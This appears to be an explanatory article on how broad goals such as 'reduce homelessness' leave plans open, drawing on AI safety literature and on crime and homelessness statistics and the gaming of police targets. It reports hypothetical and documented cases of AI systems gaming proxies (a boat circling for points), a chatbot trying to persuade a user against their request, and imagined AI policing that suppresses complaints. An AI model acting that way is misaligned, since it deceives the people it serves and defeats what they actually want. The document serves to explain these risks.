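# Broad goals such as reducing crime or homelessness, and the many ways an AI could pursue them

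## What makes a goal broad, vague or open-ended

A mayor might tell a housing department to "reduce homelessness in this city", and someone could now give the same instruction to an AI system that can draft budgets, send messages and place orders. The instruction gives a direction of change but doesn't specify who counts as homeless, what the city may give up to lower the number, or how low the number has to go. For more than a decade, researchers in AI safety (the field that studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it) have argued that leaving such questions open becomes dangerous when a very capable system decides the answers.

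To satisfy the instruction to reduce homelessness, the city could build housing, open shelters, pay homeless people to move elsewhere, or jail anyone who sleeps on the street. Suppose it judges success by the number of people sleeping rough on a given night, which is only one way to measure homelessness. In this made-up example, the number is 1,000 tonight, and a year from now it would be 700 with the new housing, 500 with the shelters, 400 with the payments and 200 with the arrests. Jail lowers the number most, but most mayors would rank the plans differently, and many would deny that jailing someone ends their homelessness.

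### The basic terms

A plan is a course of action that a system could choose. (Technical papers call a rule for choosing actions a "policy", but in discussions of crime and housing that word is better kept for what governments adopt.) Plans usually come in layers. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes a hierarchy with broad goals at the top, subgoals in the middle and specific actions at the bottom. For the city, a subgoal might be to lease the empty hotel by the station, and a specific action might be to email the hotel's owner. The instruction leaves choices open at every layer.

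An outcome is the state of the world after a plan has been carried out, including everything the plan changed. The outcome of the jail plan includes both the 800 people in cells and the 200 still on the street. A side effect is a change that the goal does not mention.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines a goal as a favoured set of outcomes. A system plans towards a goal if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to those outcomes. This definition doesn't require feelings or consciousness. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, takes a similarly practical view, in which it makes sense to speak of a self-driving car's goal as long as doing so helps to predict what the car will do. Not everyone expects advanced systems to have goals, even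 in this minimal sense. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, cites Eric Drexler's argument that developers could and should build highly capable systems without goals.

The objective is the rule by which a system scores outcomes. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, explains it with the enchanted broom that fills a cauldron for Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*. Mickey writes a rule that scores a full cauldron highly. He then writes a program that looks through the available actions, predicts the score each would bring and outputs one whose predicted score is high. Because the program cannot be sure what an action will lead to, it works with an expected score:

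expected score of a plan = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome under that plan × score of the outcome)

If paying people to leave had an even chance of ending with 300 or 500 rough sleepers, the expected number would be 400, the made-up figure above. A maximiser is a system that always picks the plan with the highest expected score. This is an idealisation, because no real system has time to examine every plan, and Soares requires only that his broom score as high as its resources allow.

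AI systems often pursue a proxy, a measure or stated objective that stands in for what people want. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) gives the example of an AI financial adviser initially designed to maximise a client's expected wealth at retirement, although the client wanted a comfortable retirement. The adviser pursued an extremely risky investment strategy. Such a strategy can raise expected wealth because a small chance of a fortune increases the average, even if most other outcomes are poor. The designers then changed the objective to maximising the probability of reaching the minimum amount needed for a comfortable retirement.

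The client in that example is the adviser's principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts. The term comes from law and economics, where shareholders are the principals of a company's directors. An AI system can have several principals at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists itself, the businesses that build products on its models and the end users as Claude's principals. The principals of the city's system might be the developer, the housing department and the mayor. The people who sleep rough would usually not be among them, though the plan affects them most.

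### Properties that are easy to confuse

"Broad", "vague", "open-ended" and "badly specified" are different criticisms of a goal like "reduce crime", though people use them interchangeably. One can apply to a goal when the others don't.

Ngo and colleagues define broadly scoped goals as those that apply to "long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks, or unprecedented situations". Reducing crime meets all of these criteria, unlike fetching a coffee, because it covers a whole population for years, involves street lighting and schooling as well as policing, and would eventually apply to offences that don't exist yet. In a note to the definition, they count a goal as broader if it still applies when a system could achieve it to an extreme extent, when it conflicts sharply with another goal, when the case is not a typical example of it, or when the system has only a small chance of affecting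 the result.

A broad goal can be fairly precise. The made-up target "Keep recorded homicides in this country below 300 a year until 2100" covers a whole country and many decades, but there is little doubt about what it means, and each year either meets it or does not.

A goal is ambiguous if its wording fits several different target outcomes. Even a narrow goal can be ambiguous. "Fetch a coffee" might mean a hot drink or a bag of beans. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, uses the same errand to distinguish following a command literally from acting on its intended meaning. Even a narrow rule with a number in it is harder to make precise than it looks. In an experiment reported in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, fifty-two programmers independently wrote code to enforce simple speed limits. Run on the same real-world data, their programs differed significantly in the number and type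 of citations they issued. For broad social goals, the problem may go deeper than wording. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, hold that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good and that talk of "optimal solutions" to social problems makes no sense "unless severe qualifications are imposed first". On that view, a mayor cannot always clear up the ambiguity by explaining what she meant.

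The goal "cut burglaries on this street by a tenth by June" is narrow and has a very clear target, but it doesn't specify which means are acceptable. A system could arrange for better locks, or it could have the police stop every teenager who walks past. An instruction is underspecified if it lacks something needed to choose the right action, even if nobody disputes its aim. Making a goal narrower limits where things can go wrong, but doesn't by itself rule out bad plans.

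Unlike "reduce crime", the burglary instruction has a point at which it is finished. A goal is open-ended if no level of success counts as finishing it. Each burglary prevented reduces crime further. A narrow goal can also be open-ended. "Collect as much money for the shelter as you can at this stall before six o'clock" sets a time to stop, but no sum is ever enough. Soares contrasts open-ended goals with limited, "task-like" ones and warns that the wording may not settle which kind a system is pursuing. Filling one cauldron looks like a task, but a program that maximises the expected score can go on looking for ways to make it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full.

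That leaves plain error, where the objective favours something its author did not want and would correct on noticing it. Bales and colleagues describe a well-known case in which designers wanted a system to win a boat race in a video game but rewarded it for in-game points. The boat steered in circles, collecting points indefinitely. The goal was narrow and the points were unambiguous, but they were the wrong thing to reward. Similarly, the burglary goal would contain an error if a clerk entered the wrong street, but it would be no broader, vaguer or more open-ended. "Reduce crime", on the other hand, may contain no error, because lower crime may be just what the mayor wants. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) allow for both cases. They attribute "specification gaming", in which a system accomplishes a task in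 a way its users did not want, to either a misspecified task or an underspecified one.

A goal can be broad in one sense and narrow in another. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) describes an operator who is dismayed to find that his system also increases political polarisation, and attributes this to an "excessively narrow goal". Narrow here means that the goal includes too few of the things people value. "Reduce crime" is narrow in this sense but broad in where it applies, and much of the worry about such goals comes from that combination.

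### Goals in words and goals acquired in training

So far this section has covered goals that somebody writes down, in words or in code. But developers train modern AI systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line, and a trained system may end up with a goal that nobody wrote. *Aligned with Whom?* divides the principal's job into working out the goal, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to translate it correctly into action. A mayor who has never decided whether a shelter bed counts as a home hasn't finished the first part. The clerk who types the wrong street gets the second part wrong. The third part can fail even when the mayor knows what she wants and the clerk types it correctly, because the system may have acquired a different goal in training.

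Bales and colleagues describe a system trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept picking them up in places without monsters, where the effort was wasted. Google DeepMind (2022) points out that a system could acquire an undesired goal even when the specification rewards only the intended behaviour, because systems with different goals may behave identically throughout training. To take an invented example, a system trained on records in which homelessness fell only where shelters filled up might acquire the goal of filling shelters, and keep filling them in a city with a thousand empty flats. Gipiškis and colleagues give an example in which a learned goal conflicts with the user's request. A scheduling chatbot has learned from a user's habits to book meetings in restaurants. When the pandemic comes and the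 user asks for an online meeting, the chatbot tries to persuade the user that the restaurant is safe.

The definition of broad scope was written for goals that a system acquires in training, and these may be broader or narrower than the instructions it receives. A chatbot with no aim beyond answering the current question could respond to "reduce crime" with a list of suggestions and stop. Ngo and colleagues worry more about a system that receives a narrow instruction but has a broader goal. They suggest that training may favour goals with fewer restrictions because these are simpler to represent, so a system would learn "follow instructions" more readily than "follow instructions up to a particular time step".

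### The argument for danger

The public usually hears the argument as a story about wishes. Bales and colleagues mention King Midas and the genies. *The HAL dilemma*, an essay from the American think tank Brookings, imagines someone asking a system to "solve climate change". The system calculates that reducing the human population would be the most efficient way. The argument behind these stories has six premises.

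1. The goal fits many plans. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) contrasts predicting when a machine part will fail, where hardly anyone disputes the goal or the method, with helping pupils to learn better, where people may agree on the goal and still face countless strategies. Reducing homelessness resembles the second case.

2. These plans differ in ways that the goal does not mention. New flats, bus tickets and arrests have very different consequences for the people concerned, and none of that appears in a count of rough sleepers. *AI Narrative Breakdown* adds that the choice between strategies is often not a technical question at all.

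3. A capable system ranks the plans by the goal alone. Whatever the scoring rule omits gets no weight, so a plan that ends with 200 people on the street beats one that ends with 700.

4. Some of the top-ranked plans do great harm. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Such a system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. In the city, the objective depends on the count, and personal liberty is among the remaining variables.

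5. The system will not fill the gaps as people would wish. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026) puts this down to strict literalism combined with a lack of the context that people share. Soares's version does not need the system to misunderstand anyone. A system could have an accurate picture of what the mayor meant, as one more fact about the world, while its objective remained the count.

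6. People cannot fill all the gaps in advance. According to *Aligned with Whom?*, human goals are often amorphous, understood intuitively and hard to express. CSIRO's *AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, grants that extra rules such as a ban on hacking third parties may help, but holds that nobody can predict every route a capable agent might discover.

If all six hold, giving a broad goal to a capable system risks great harm, even if everyone involved means well and the goal is good.

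The argument depends on both of the last two premises. The mayor could safely leave gaps in her goal if the system reliably filled them as she would wish, and taking her words literally would do no harm if she could close every gap beforehand. The argument also assumes that the system can carry out its chosen plan. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the relevant distinction between a financial adviser that can only recommend trades and one that executes them. Similarly, if the system could only recommend jailing rough sleepers, the mayor would still have to be willing to do it.

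## What "reduce crime" and "reduce homelessness" leave undecided

The argument for danger assumes that a broad goal fits many plans and that these plans differ in ways the goal does not specify. Official statistics on crime and homelessness are a good test of both assumptions. To judge whether a plan has reduced either, somebody has to decide what counts as a case, which territory and period to cover, how to measure, which baseline to use, how to weight cases of different severity, and what the plan may sacrifice. Governments must answer most of these questions before publishing any figures, and they have answered them in several incompatible ways.

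### What counts as a crime

A crime is an act that the law forbids, so a legislature can lower crime by repealing laws. Suppose that police in a city record 10,000 offences a year, of which 2,000 are possession of cannabis. If the legislature legalises possession, recorded crime falls by a fifth, even if residents smoke as much as before. Sometimes people want repeal. Parliament legalised private sex between adult men in England and Wales in 1967, and few people today would say that the police should have reduced those crimes some other way. Legalising burglary would also reduce crime, and the wording of the goal does not distinguish between the two repeals.

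Statistical definitions can have a similar effect. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), which compiles US police figures, gives 26.9 rapes per 100,000 people in 2012 and 36.5 in 2013. In 2013 the FBI adopted a definition that no longer required the act to be "forcible", which presumably accounts for most of the increase. The FBI's headline totals also leave out many crimes. "Violent crime" covers murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault (roughly, an attack with a weapon or one meant to cause serious injury), and "property crime" covers burglary, theft and vehicle theft. Neither includes fraud, although police reported 983,088 fraud victims to the FBI in 2025. Preventing fraud would therefore not help an AI system that had been told to lower the two totals.

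The violent crime rate counts a murder and an aggravated assault equally. The FBI estimates that there were 327.6 violent crimes per 100,000 people in 2025, including 238.0 aggravated assaults and 4.1 murders. Preventing one in fifty aggravated assaults would therefore lower the rate more than preventing every murder. Statisticians can weight offences by gravity, and Britain's Office for National Statistics has published a score that does this using the sentences courts hand down. But those weights reflect the courts' judgement, which the person who asked for less crime may not share.

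### Police records and victim surveys

Police can record only the crimes they learn about. To estimate the rest, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics runs the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), in which interviewers ask people aged 12 or older what crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. For 2024, the bureau estimated 23.3 violent victimisations per 1,000 people, and police learned of 11.2 of these (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2025). The share that police learn about varies a lot by offence. According to the bureau's *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, it was about 73% for robberies and 69% for aggravated assaults, but only 40% for simple assaults (less serious attacks without a weapon) and 24% for rapes and sexual assaults.

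A fall in police figures can therefore mean fewer crimes or fewer victims coming forward. In a hypothetical city with 1,000 sexual assaults a year, police learn of 24%, or 240. A new support service prevents 100 assaults and gives more victims the confidence to report, so police learn of 30% of the remaining 900, or 270. Sexual assault has fallen by a tenth, but police figures have risen by an eighth. A plan that made reporting more unpleasant would look like a success, and some police forces have found ways to exploit this gap between reported and actual crime.

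The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes this gap in *What failure looks like* (2019), where he contrasts goals that are easy to measure with the harder ones people care about. His examples include reducing reported crimes versus actually preventing crime, and reported life satisfaction versus living a good life. He argues that trial and error works well for reducing reported crimes because the results of each attempt can soon be counted, whereas prevented crimes aren't recorded, so finding out what prevents crime takes more reasoning and judgement. He imagines law enforcement that at first lowers complaints by doing its job, but eventually does so by suppressing them and giving citizens a false sense of security.

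Victim surveys soften this contrast because they count some crimes the police never hear about, but they still don't give the true number. Interviewers can't question murder victims, and they miss people who sleep on the street because they only visit households. CBS News reports that only 53% of eligible households completed interviews for the 2025 survey.

Survey estimates of crime also depend on how the questions are worded. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Overview of the NCVS Instrument Redesign* explains that the bureau switched to a new questionnaire in 2025. The Good Men Project's *Violent, Property Crime Victimization Rates Fell in 2025, Federal Data Shows* describes the new questions as shorter and more specific, to help people recall incidents. The article compares the 2025 results with 2024 rates that add up to 28.7 violent victimisations per 1,000 people, nearly a quarter higher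 than the 23.3 the bureau first published for 2024. The new questions probably explain the difference, since the bureau had said it would release 2024 estimates based on them separately.

Estimates of how far violent crime fell in 2025 depend on the source and on which offenses are counted. The FBI estimates that aggravated assault fell by 7.2%, while the preliminary survey results show a fall of 31%. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because even a large survey finds few aggravated assaults. In the survey, violent crime fell by 25% if simple assault is excluded and by about 10% if it is included.

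The measures at least agree on the direction. Thaddeus Johnson, a criminologist at Georgia State University, told The Good Men Project that this agreement made him much more confident that crime had really declined. His inference is fair and suggests that the choice of measure often matters less than the examples above imply. But the choice matters more when somebody uses the measure to choose a plan. Police records and victim surveys tend to move together when the amount of crime changes, but they may not if a plan also changes how often people report crimes to the police.

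### Who counts as homeless, and where

The US government's best-known figure for homelessness comes from a count that local planning bodies carry out on one night in January for the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). *Homelessness* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, explains that federal law treats people as homeless if they lack "a fixed, regular, and adequate nighttime residence". The count includes people sleeping in places not meant for it, such as cars and parks, and people in emergency shelters, transitional housing or "safe havens". It leaves out people who are about to lose their homes, although the legal definition covers some of them. The education provisions of the same statute are broader still, and include children whose families have moved in with someone else after losing their housing. If a family leaves a shelter to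 sleep on a cousin's floor, HUD's count falls, but the school may still list the children as homeless.

Chronic homelessness is a narrower official category, which requires a disability and at least a year without a home, either continuously or over four spells in three years. The count for one category can fall while the total rises, or rise while the total falls, so an official could truthfully have reported either success or failure in both 2024 and 2025. In 2024, HUD counted 771,480 homeless people, the highest total on record, while the number of homeless veterans fell to 32,882, the lowest since HUD began counting them in 2009. A year later the total had dropped, but the number of chronically homeless individuals had risen from 152,585 to a record 155,750, according to Legis1, a political data service.

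The 2025 homeless count was 745,652, including 266,320 people on the street. HUD's announcement, reproduced in Contra Costa News' *HUD Releases 2025 Annual Homelessness Assessment Report to Congress* (2026), reports a rise of 27% since 2013 and a fall of 3% since 2024. The count has risen 36% from its 2016 low of 549,928. Crime trends also depend on the baseline. The 2025 rate of aggravated assault was about 8% lower than in 2024 but 4% higher than in 2013.

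All these baselines are past years, but a mayor who asks for less crime may want less than there would have been without the plan. Violent crime fell by an estimated 9.3% across the United States in 2025. If it fell by 5% in one city, a system that had been in charge of policing there could report progress even though the city might have done better without it. In a year when rents rise sharply, a plan that keeps homelessness level may be a good one.

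The goal of reducing homelessness also leaves open which territory to measure. The trade outlet WRE News reports that HUD found homelessness fell in 22 states and the District of Columbia between 2024 and 2025. The total fell by 12,500 in New York and 11,300 in Illinois, which together equal about nine-tenths of the net national fall of 25,828. Both states had attributed their large increases the year before at least partly to immigration. The national figure is a poor guide to what happened in a typical state, and a state's figure can fall because people moved to another state.

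### One night or a whole year

HUD also estimates how many people use shelters at some point during a year. *HUD Releases the 2022 Annual Homelessness Assessment Report Part 2* gives 1,388,000 for the twelve months to September 2022. The one-night count in January 2022 was about 582,000, calculated from the increase reported in the National Low Income Housing Coalition's article *HUD Releases 2023 Annual Homeless Assessment Report* (2023). The yearly figure is more than twice as high even though it omits people who slept only outdoors.

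There is no contradiction here, because many people are homeless for a short time. If the numbers are fairly steady:

people homeless on a given night ≈ people who become homeless each day × average number of days they stay homeless

Suppose 10 people become homeless in a city each day and stay homeless for 100 days on average. On any night, 1,000 people are homeless. Over a year, the total is those 1,000 plus 3,650 newcomers, or 4,650 if nobody becomes homeless twice. Suppose also that faster rehousing would cut the average stay to 70 days, while preventing evictions would cut the number of newcomers to 7 a day. Either plan would lower the one-night count to 700, but the yearly total would fall to 4,350 with faster rehousing and to 3,255 with fewer evictions. A system that looked only at the one-night count would have no reason to prefer either plan, even though preventing evictions would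 lower the yearly total much more.

The yearly figure would be awkward to use as a guide. *Homelessness* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, found that the latest estimates were from fiscal year 2022. Local databases covered only 77% of shelter beds in 2024. For the rest, HUD's contractor estimates the number of people by multiplying the number of beds by the average number of people per bed at similar shelters. The auditors could not reproduce the contractor's decisions about which local data were good enough to use. The one-night count is more current, but it also has gaps. HUD requires a count of people outdoors only every other year, and Legis1 notes that 29 of almost 400 local bodies did not do one in 2025.

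The choice of period also determines which plans look worthwhile. New flats take years to build, and better schooling might not lower crime until the pupils are adults. If the mayor wants results before the next election, she has ruled out most such plans, perhaps without meaning to.

### Three plans for one city

The choice of plan depends on what "reduce homelessness" means. For example, a hypothetical city has 1,000 homeless people, 600 sleeping outside and 400 in shelters, and can afford only one of three plans. It can open 500 more shelter beds, which people sleeping outside would fill at once. It can buy tickets out of town for 400 people, including 300 who sleep outside, and all 400 would remain homeless elsewhere. Or it can provide permanent housing for 300 people, including 250 who sleep outside.

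| | Sleeping outside in the city | Homeless in the city | Change in the country's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 600 | 1,000 | none |
| Shelter beds | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| Tickets out of town | 300 | 600 | none |
| Permanent housing | 350 | 700 | 300 fewer |

Shelter beds rank first if the city wants as few people as possible sleeping outside. Tickets rank first if it wants the fewest homeless people within its borders, and permanent housing ranks first if it wants to reduce homelessness nationwide. All three are ordinary readings of "reduce homelessness". Permanent housing is the only plan that gives anyone a home, but it ranks below tickets on the first two readings.

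One might hope to avoid the choice by combining the measures. Suppose that a night outside counts as *w* times as bad as a night in a shelter. The city's score, where lower is better, is then the number of people in shelters plus *w* times the number outside:

- shelter beds: 900 + 100*w*
- tickets out of town: 300 + 300*w*
- permanent housing: 350 + 350*w*

Tickets are the best option if *w* is below 3, and shelter beds are if it is above 3. Permanent housing never is, because the score leaves out people who have left the city. If the score covers the whole country, and those who leave sleep in the same conditions as before, the tickets achieve nothing and their score returns to 400 + 600*w*. Permanent housing is then best if *w* is below 2.2, and shelter beds are if it is above 2.2. With *w* at 2.5, tickets are best by the city's score and shelter beds by the country's. Combining the measures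 avoids a choice between them but requires choosing a weight and a territory, and the mayor's instruction specifies neither.

### What may be given up

The table also covers only homelessness, not what each plan costs, whether people wanted to leave town, or whether they left friends and doctors behind. A plan that sends willing people to relatives with a spare room is very different from one that puts people on a bus under threat of arrest, even if the same number leave.

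The goal of reducing crime leaves out even more. Better street lighting, a curfew for everyone under 25, and cameras in every stairwell might all prevent some robberies, but crime statistics don't count the evenings young people would lose to the curfew. *Aligned with Whom?* treats surveillance as a burden on people who never agreed to it, and suggests that many forms of mass surveillance may be too harmful for any benefit to justify.

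Some harms improve the figures. HUD's January count leaves out anyone who spends that night in jail, because they are neither on the street nor in a shelter. The plan to jail rough sleepers would therefore reduce homelessness by the official measure, even though the mayor does not consider a cell a home. The victim survey also misses violence between prisoners, because it does not interview them. Pursuing one goal can also set back the other. If a city makes it an offence to sleep in a park, fewer people may sleep there, but it has more crime because those who still do are now breaking the law.

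### Can anyone state the problem fully?

Rittel and Webber argued in 1973 that no instruction, however long, could settle all this in advance, because problems of social planning have no definitive formulation. They called such problems "wicked". An engineer can state a chess problem or an equation in full and hand it to someone else to solve. But a planner who wants to describe poverty has to ask whether it consists in low income, and if so, whether low income comes from a weak economy or a lack of skills. If the cause is a lack of skills, the problem now includes the schools. Each explanation points to a different remedy, so the planner would have to think of every possible remedy before describing the problem in full.

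In the United States, supporters of "housing first", which offers permanent homes without first requiring treatment or sobriety, see homelessness mainly as a lack of housing. In HUD's announcement of the 2025 figures, Secretary Scott Turner said that this approach had failed and that the department was restoring programmes to "advance recovery and self-sufficiency", which suggests that he sees addiction and dependence as at least part of the problem. Both sides could accept the count of 745,652 and still disagree about what an AI system should do to lower it.

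Later writers have thought the idea of wicked problems too sweeping. In *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2017), John Alford and Brian Head argue that accounts of such problems tend to treat them all as equally intractable, even though they vary in how hard they are to understand and how much the people involved disagree. They also argue that many writers set the standard of success too high by treating anything short of a complete solution as failure.

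The record on veterans gives this criticism some support. In 2009 the federal government set a goal of ending homelessness among veterans, a group that is fairly easy to define. By 2024 the number of homeless veterans had fallen to its lowest recorded level, while total homelessness had reached its highest. The goal may not have caused that fall. But a clear definition isn't enough. In 2001 the government set a goal of ending chronic homelessness, which has a detailed legal definition, and the number of chronically homeless people is now at a record high.

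This criticism does not refute the claim that broad goals fit many plans, because a short instruction can leave important choices open even if the problem can be stated. But if Alford and Head are right, a patient official could settle more of those choices than Rittel and Webber suggest.

### Unstated and unsettled intentions

Whether the official can close a gap in an instruction depends on why it is there. *Aligned with Whom?* separates working out a goal from conveying it, and a gap can arise at either step. Sometimes the mayor has a view and has not mentioned it. If the official asks whether the city may reduce homelessness by putting people on buses to the next county, or reduce crime by legalising burglary, she will say no at once, as she would have last week. A question is enough to bring out unstated intentions like these.

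On other points she has no settled view to report. She may never have considered how many nights in a shelter are as bad as one night outside, yet in the made-up city the best plan depends on whether the answer is above or below 3. She may also be unsure how much surveillance she would accept to prevent a hundred robberies, or whether to spend the budget on a few people who have been homeless for years or on many who need a month's rent. If someone presses her for a number, she will probably give one, but she might have given a different one if they had worded the question differently or asked after a bad week in the shelters. A system that treated the number as what she had wanted all along would overestimate how much it had learned.

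A mayor usually knows whether she means her own city and her own term, even if she doesn't say so. Her definitions may be only partly settled. She knows that a jail cell is not a home, but may not have decided whether someone sleeping on a cousin's floor is homeless. She is least likely to have decided how to weigh grave cases against minor ones and what to give up to meet the goal.

People can rule out some options before they have ranked them all. *Aligned with Whom?* points out that a society may agree that option A is better than both B and C without agreeing how B and C compare, and that rights often work this way, protecting certain things while leaving the rest open. Even one person's preferences can be incomplete in this way. The mayor may be certain that shelter beds and permanent housing are both better than tickets out of town, and so reject the tickets, without knowing whether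 she prefers beds or housing. To choose between those two, she would have to form a preference, and she might reasonably ask to see both plans in detail first.

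## How human agencies have met targets for crime and homelessness

When a mayor sets a broad goal, her subordinates have to decide whatever she leaves open. Police commanders and city officials have made such decisions for decades, trying to reduce crime and homelessness under superiors who judge them by the figures. Some improved the figures without helping anyone, while others dealt with the crime or homelessness itself.

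### Crime reports in New York

In 1994 the New York City Police Department (NYPD) introduced Compstat, a management system that combines computer maps of crime with regular meetings where senior officers question local commanders about crime in their areas. The meetings focus on "index crime", the serious offences, such as murder, robbery and burglary, that are used to calculate the published crime rate. The department later claimed that index crime had fallen by almost 80% since 1990, and police forces across the country copied the system.

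John Eterno, a former NYPD captain, and Eli Silverman, a researcher on policing, suspected that some of the fall in recorded crime came from the way officers wrote up crimes. They first surveyed retired officers with the rank of captain or above. *NYPD's Compstat* (Eterno and Silverman, 2010) reports that these managers had felt much more pressure to reduce index crime under Compstat, and that the pressure helped to explain unethical reporting. According to City Journal's *Compstat and Its Enemies*, which is hostile to the study, 157 of 309 respondents knew of changes to crime reports. That doesn't prove much by itself, because police should change a report of a stolen car if they learn the car was towed. But more than half of the commanders who knew of manipulation considered it unethical, according to *Our Most Recent Comments*, a post on the researchers' blog.

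A second survey, in 2012, covered all ranks. Eterno, Verma and Silverman emailed 4,069 retirees and analysed 1,770 of the 1,962 replies (*Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, 2014). Respondents rated the pressures on officers from 1 (least) to 10 (most), and said whether they personally knew of reports being changed to make the figures look better.

| Year of retirement | Knew of changed reports | Pressure to reduce index crime | Pressure to downgrade index crime | Pressure to report accurately |
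|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | 30.3% | 4.46 | 3.77 | 5.25 |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% | 5.45 | 4.16 | 5.75 |
| 2002–2012 | 55.5% | 6.36 | 5.63 | 5.28 |

Knowledge of manipulation was only slightly more common among officers who retired in Compstat's first years, when pressure for accuracy also rose, but much more common among those who retired later. Eterno and colleagues suggest that once reported crime had dropped by more than 60%, further decreases became harder to achieve, and a system that had started well came to focus on the numbers themselves.

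One respondent had seen a robbery recorded as a theft and an assault, both minor offences, and another had seen thefts recorded as "lost property". The Society Pages quotes a New York Times report that commanders or their aides sometimes went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints. In a statistical model that allowed for other factors, the odds that a respondent knew of manipulation rose 36% with each extra point of pressure to downgrade crimes. Rank, race and education made no significant difference.

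The survey measured how many officers knew of manipulation, not how many reports were false. Some had only heard about it, and an officer who retired in 2003 may have been describing something from the 1990s. The same people rated the pressure and reported the manipulation, so a retiree with a grudge could have exaggerated both. But all the respondents came from a list of retirees who had volunteered to help the department in emergencies, so they might have been more favourable to it.

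Most likely, crime in New York fell a great deal and officers made the fall look larger. Fuller, in *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?*, notes that systematic manipulation is hard to reconcile with the work of Franklin Zimring, a criminologist who compared police figures with independent evidence, including health records of killings and insurance claims for stolen cars. Outside evidence supports the police figures less well for assaults, which are easier to downgrade than murders. Eterno and colleagues report that emergency-room visits for assault rose by 90% between 1999 and 2006, while the police recorded a substantial decline in assaults.

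A similar dispute has since arisen in Washington. A Republican-led congressional committee concluded that the police chief had pressed subordinates to manipulate crime data and punished commanders who reported "spikes in crime" to her (Newsday, 2025). The committee's Democratic staff replied in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks on the Metropolitan* (House Oversight Democrats, 2025) that crime in the city had fallen significantly since 2023. Again, both claims could be true. In July 2026 the police agreed to all five recommendations in *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026).

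### Missing crimes in England and Wales

The New York researchers relied on memories because the NYPD would not let outsiders check its reports. In 2005 it refused even the chairman of the city's police corruption commission. In England and Wales, inspectors have been able to examine the records.

*Crime Recording Making the Victim Count* (2014), a report by the police inspectorate HMIC, examined 10,267 reports of crime from all 43 forces. Inspectors listened to the original calls and checked whether officers had recorded the crimes that callers described. The report estimated that police recorded 81% of the crimes reported to them, give or take two percentage points, and left more than 800,000 a year unrecorded. They failed to record 33% of reported violent crimes and 26% of reported sexual offences. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and found that 664 were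 wrong, including more than 200 for rape.

Downgrading, the main complaint in New York, was rare, as 96% of the records listed the right offence. The inspectors also looked for deliberate dishonesty and found little hard evidence of it. Many of the more than 17,000 police officers and staff who answered an online survey alleged misconduct, but nobody came forward with proof. Several forces did admit that chasing targets had distorted their recording in the past. HMIC mainly blamed poor supervision and ignorance of the rules. At one police station, a clerk told a woman whose handbag, money and phone had been stolen that the theft would not be recorded as a crime unless she could provide the phone's serial number. No such rule existed, and HMIC learned of the case only because an inspector was standing next to the clerk.

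Ignorance and pressure from targets may both have contributed to the errors. The inspectors found many crimes missing from the records and few that shouldn't have been there, so most of the errors made forces look better. This doesn't prove a motive, since leaving out a record is also less work than making one. But a force under pressure to show less crime has little reason to look for errors that lower its total.

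Outside checks seem to have made police crime records more complete. Until 1999, police records captured only 50 to 60% of comparable crimes in the national victim survey. By 2004, after the government had introduced a recording standard and regular audits, the share was above 90%. The audits stopped in 2007, and by 2012/13 the share had fallen to about 70%. HMIC thinks ending the audits probably contributed to the decline "as performance targets set in". In 2014 the statistics regulator withdrew the figures' accreditation as National Statistics (Office for Statistics Regulation, *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*, 2024).

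Recording has improved a lot since the inspections began. In *How effectively do the police record crime?*, HMICFRS, as the inspectorate is now called, estimates that forces recorded 94.8% of reported crime in 2023–25, leaving about 285,000 crimes a year unrecorded. Some of the improvement comes from a 2023 rule change under which police usually have to record only one crime when a victim reports, for example, stalking and another offence by the same person. HMICFRS attributes most of the rest to better practice. It also found that 2.3% of recorded crimes should not have been recorded, often in forces that were trying hard to raise their standards. Pressure to record more crime had caused some errors in the other direction, though far fewer than the inspectors had found in 2014.

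### One-way tickets out of town

Many American cities offer homeless people a free bus or plane ticket to somewhere else. The Guardian spent 18 months collecting records of about 34,240 such journeys, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Bussed Out*. The Stranger's *How Wealthy American Cities Are Busing Homeless People to Poorer Areas* (2017) reports that the records came from 16 cities and counties, and that 88% of the travellers went to places with lower incomes.

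Alastair Gee, who edited the investigation, says in PBS News Hour's *Is relocating homeless people a life line or broken system* (2017) that official reports counted these trips as an "exit from homelessness". Some travellers settled with family or friends, but others became homeless at their destination or came back. Quinn Raber travelled almost 2,300 miles from San Francisco to Indianapolis, lost his place to stay when his friend entered a drug programme, and took a bus back about a month after leaving.

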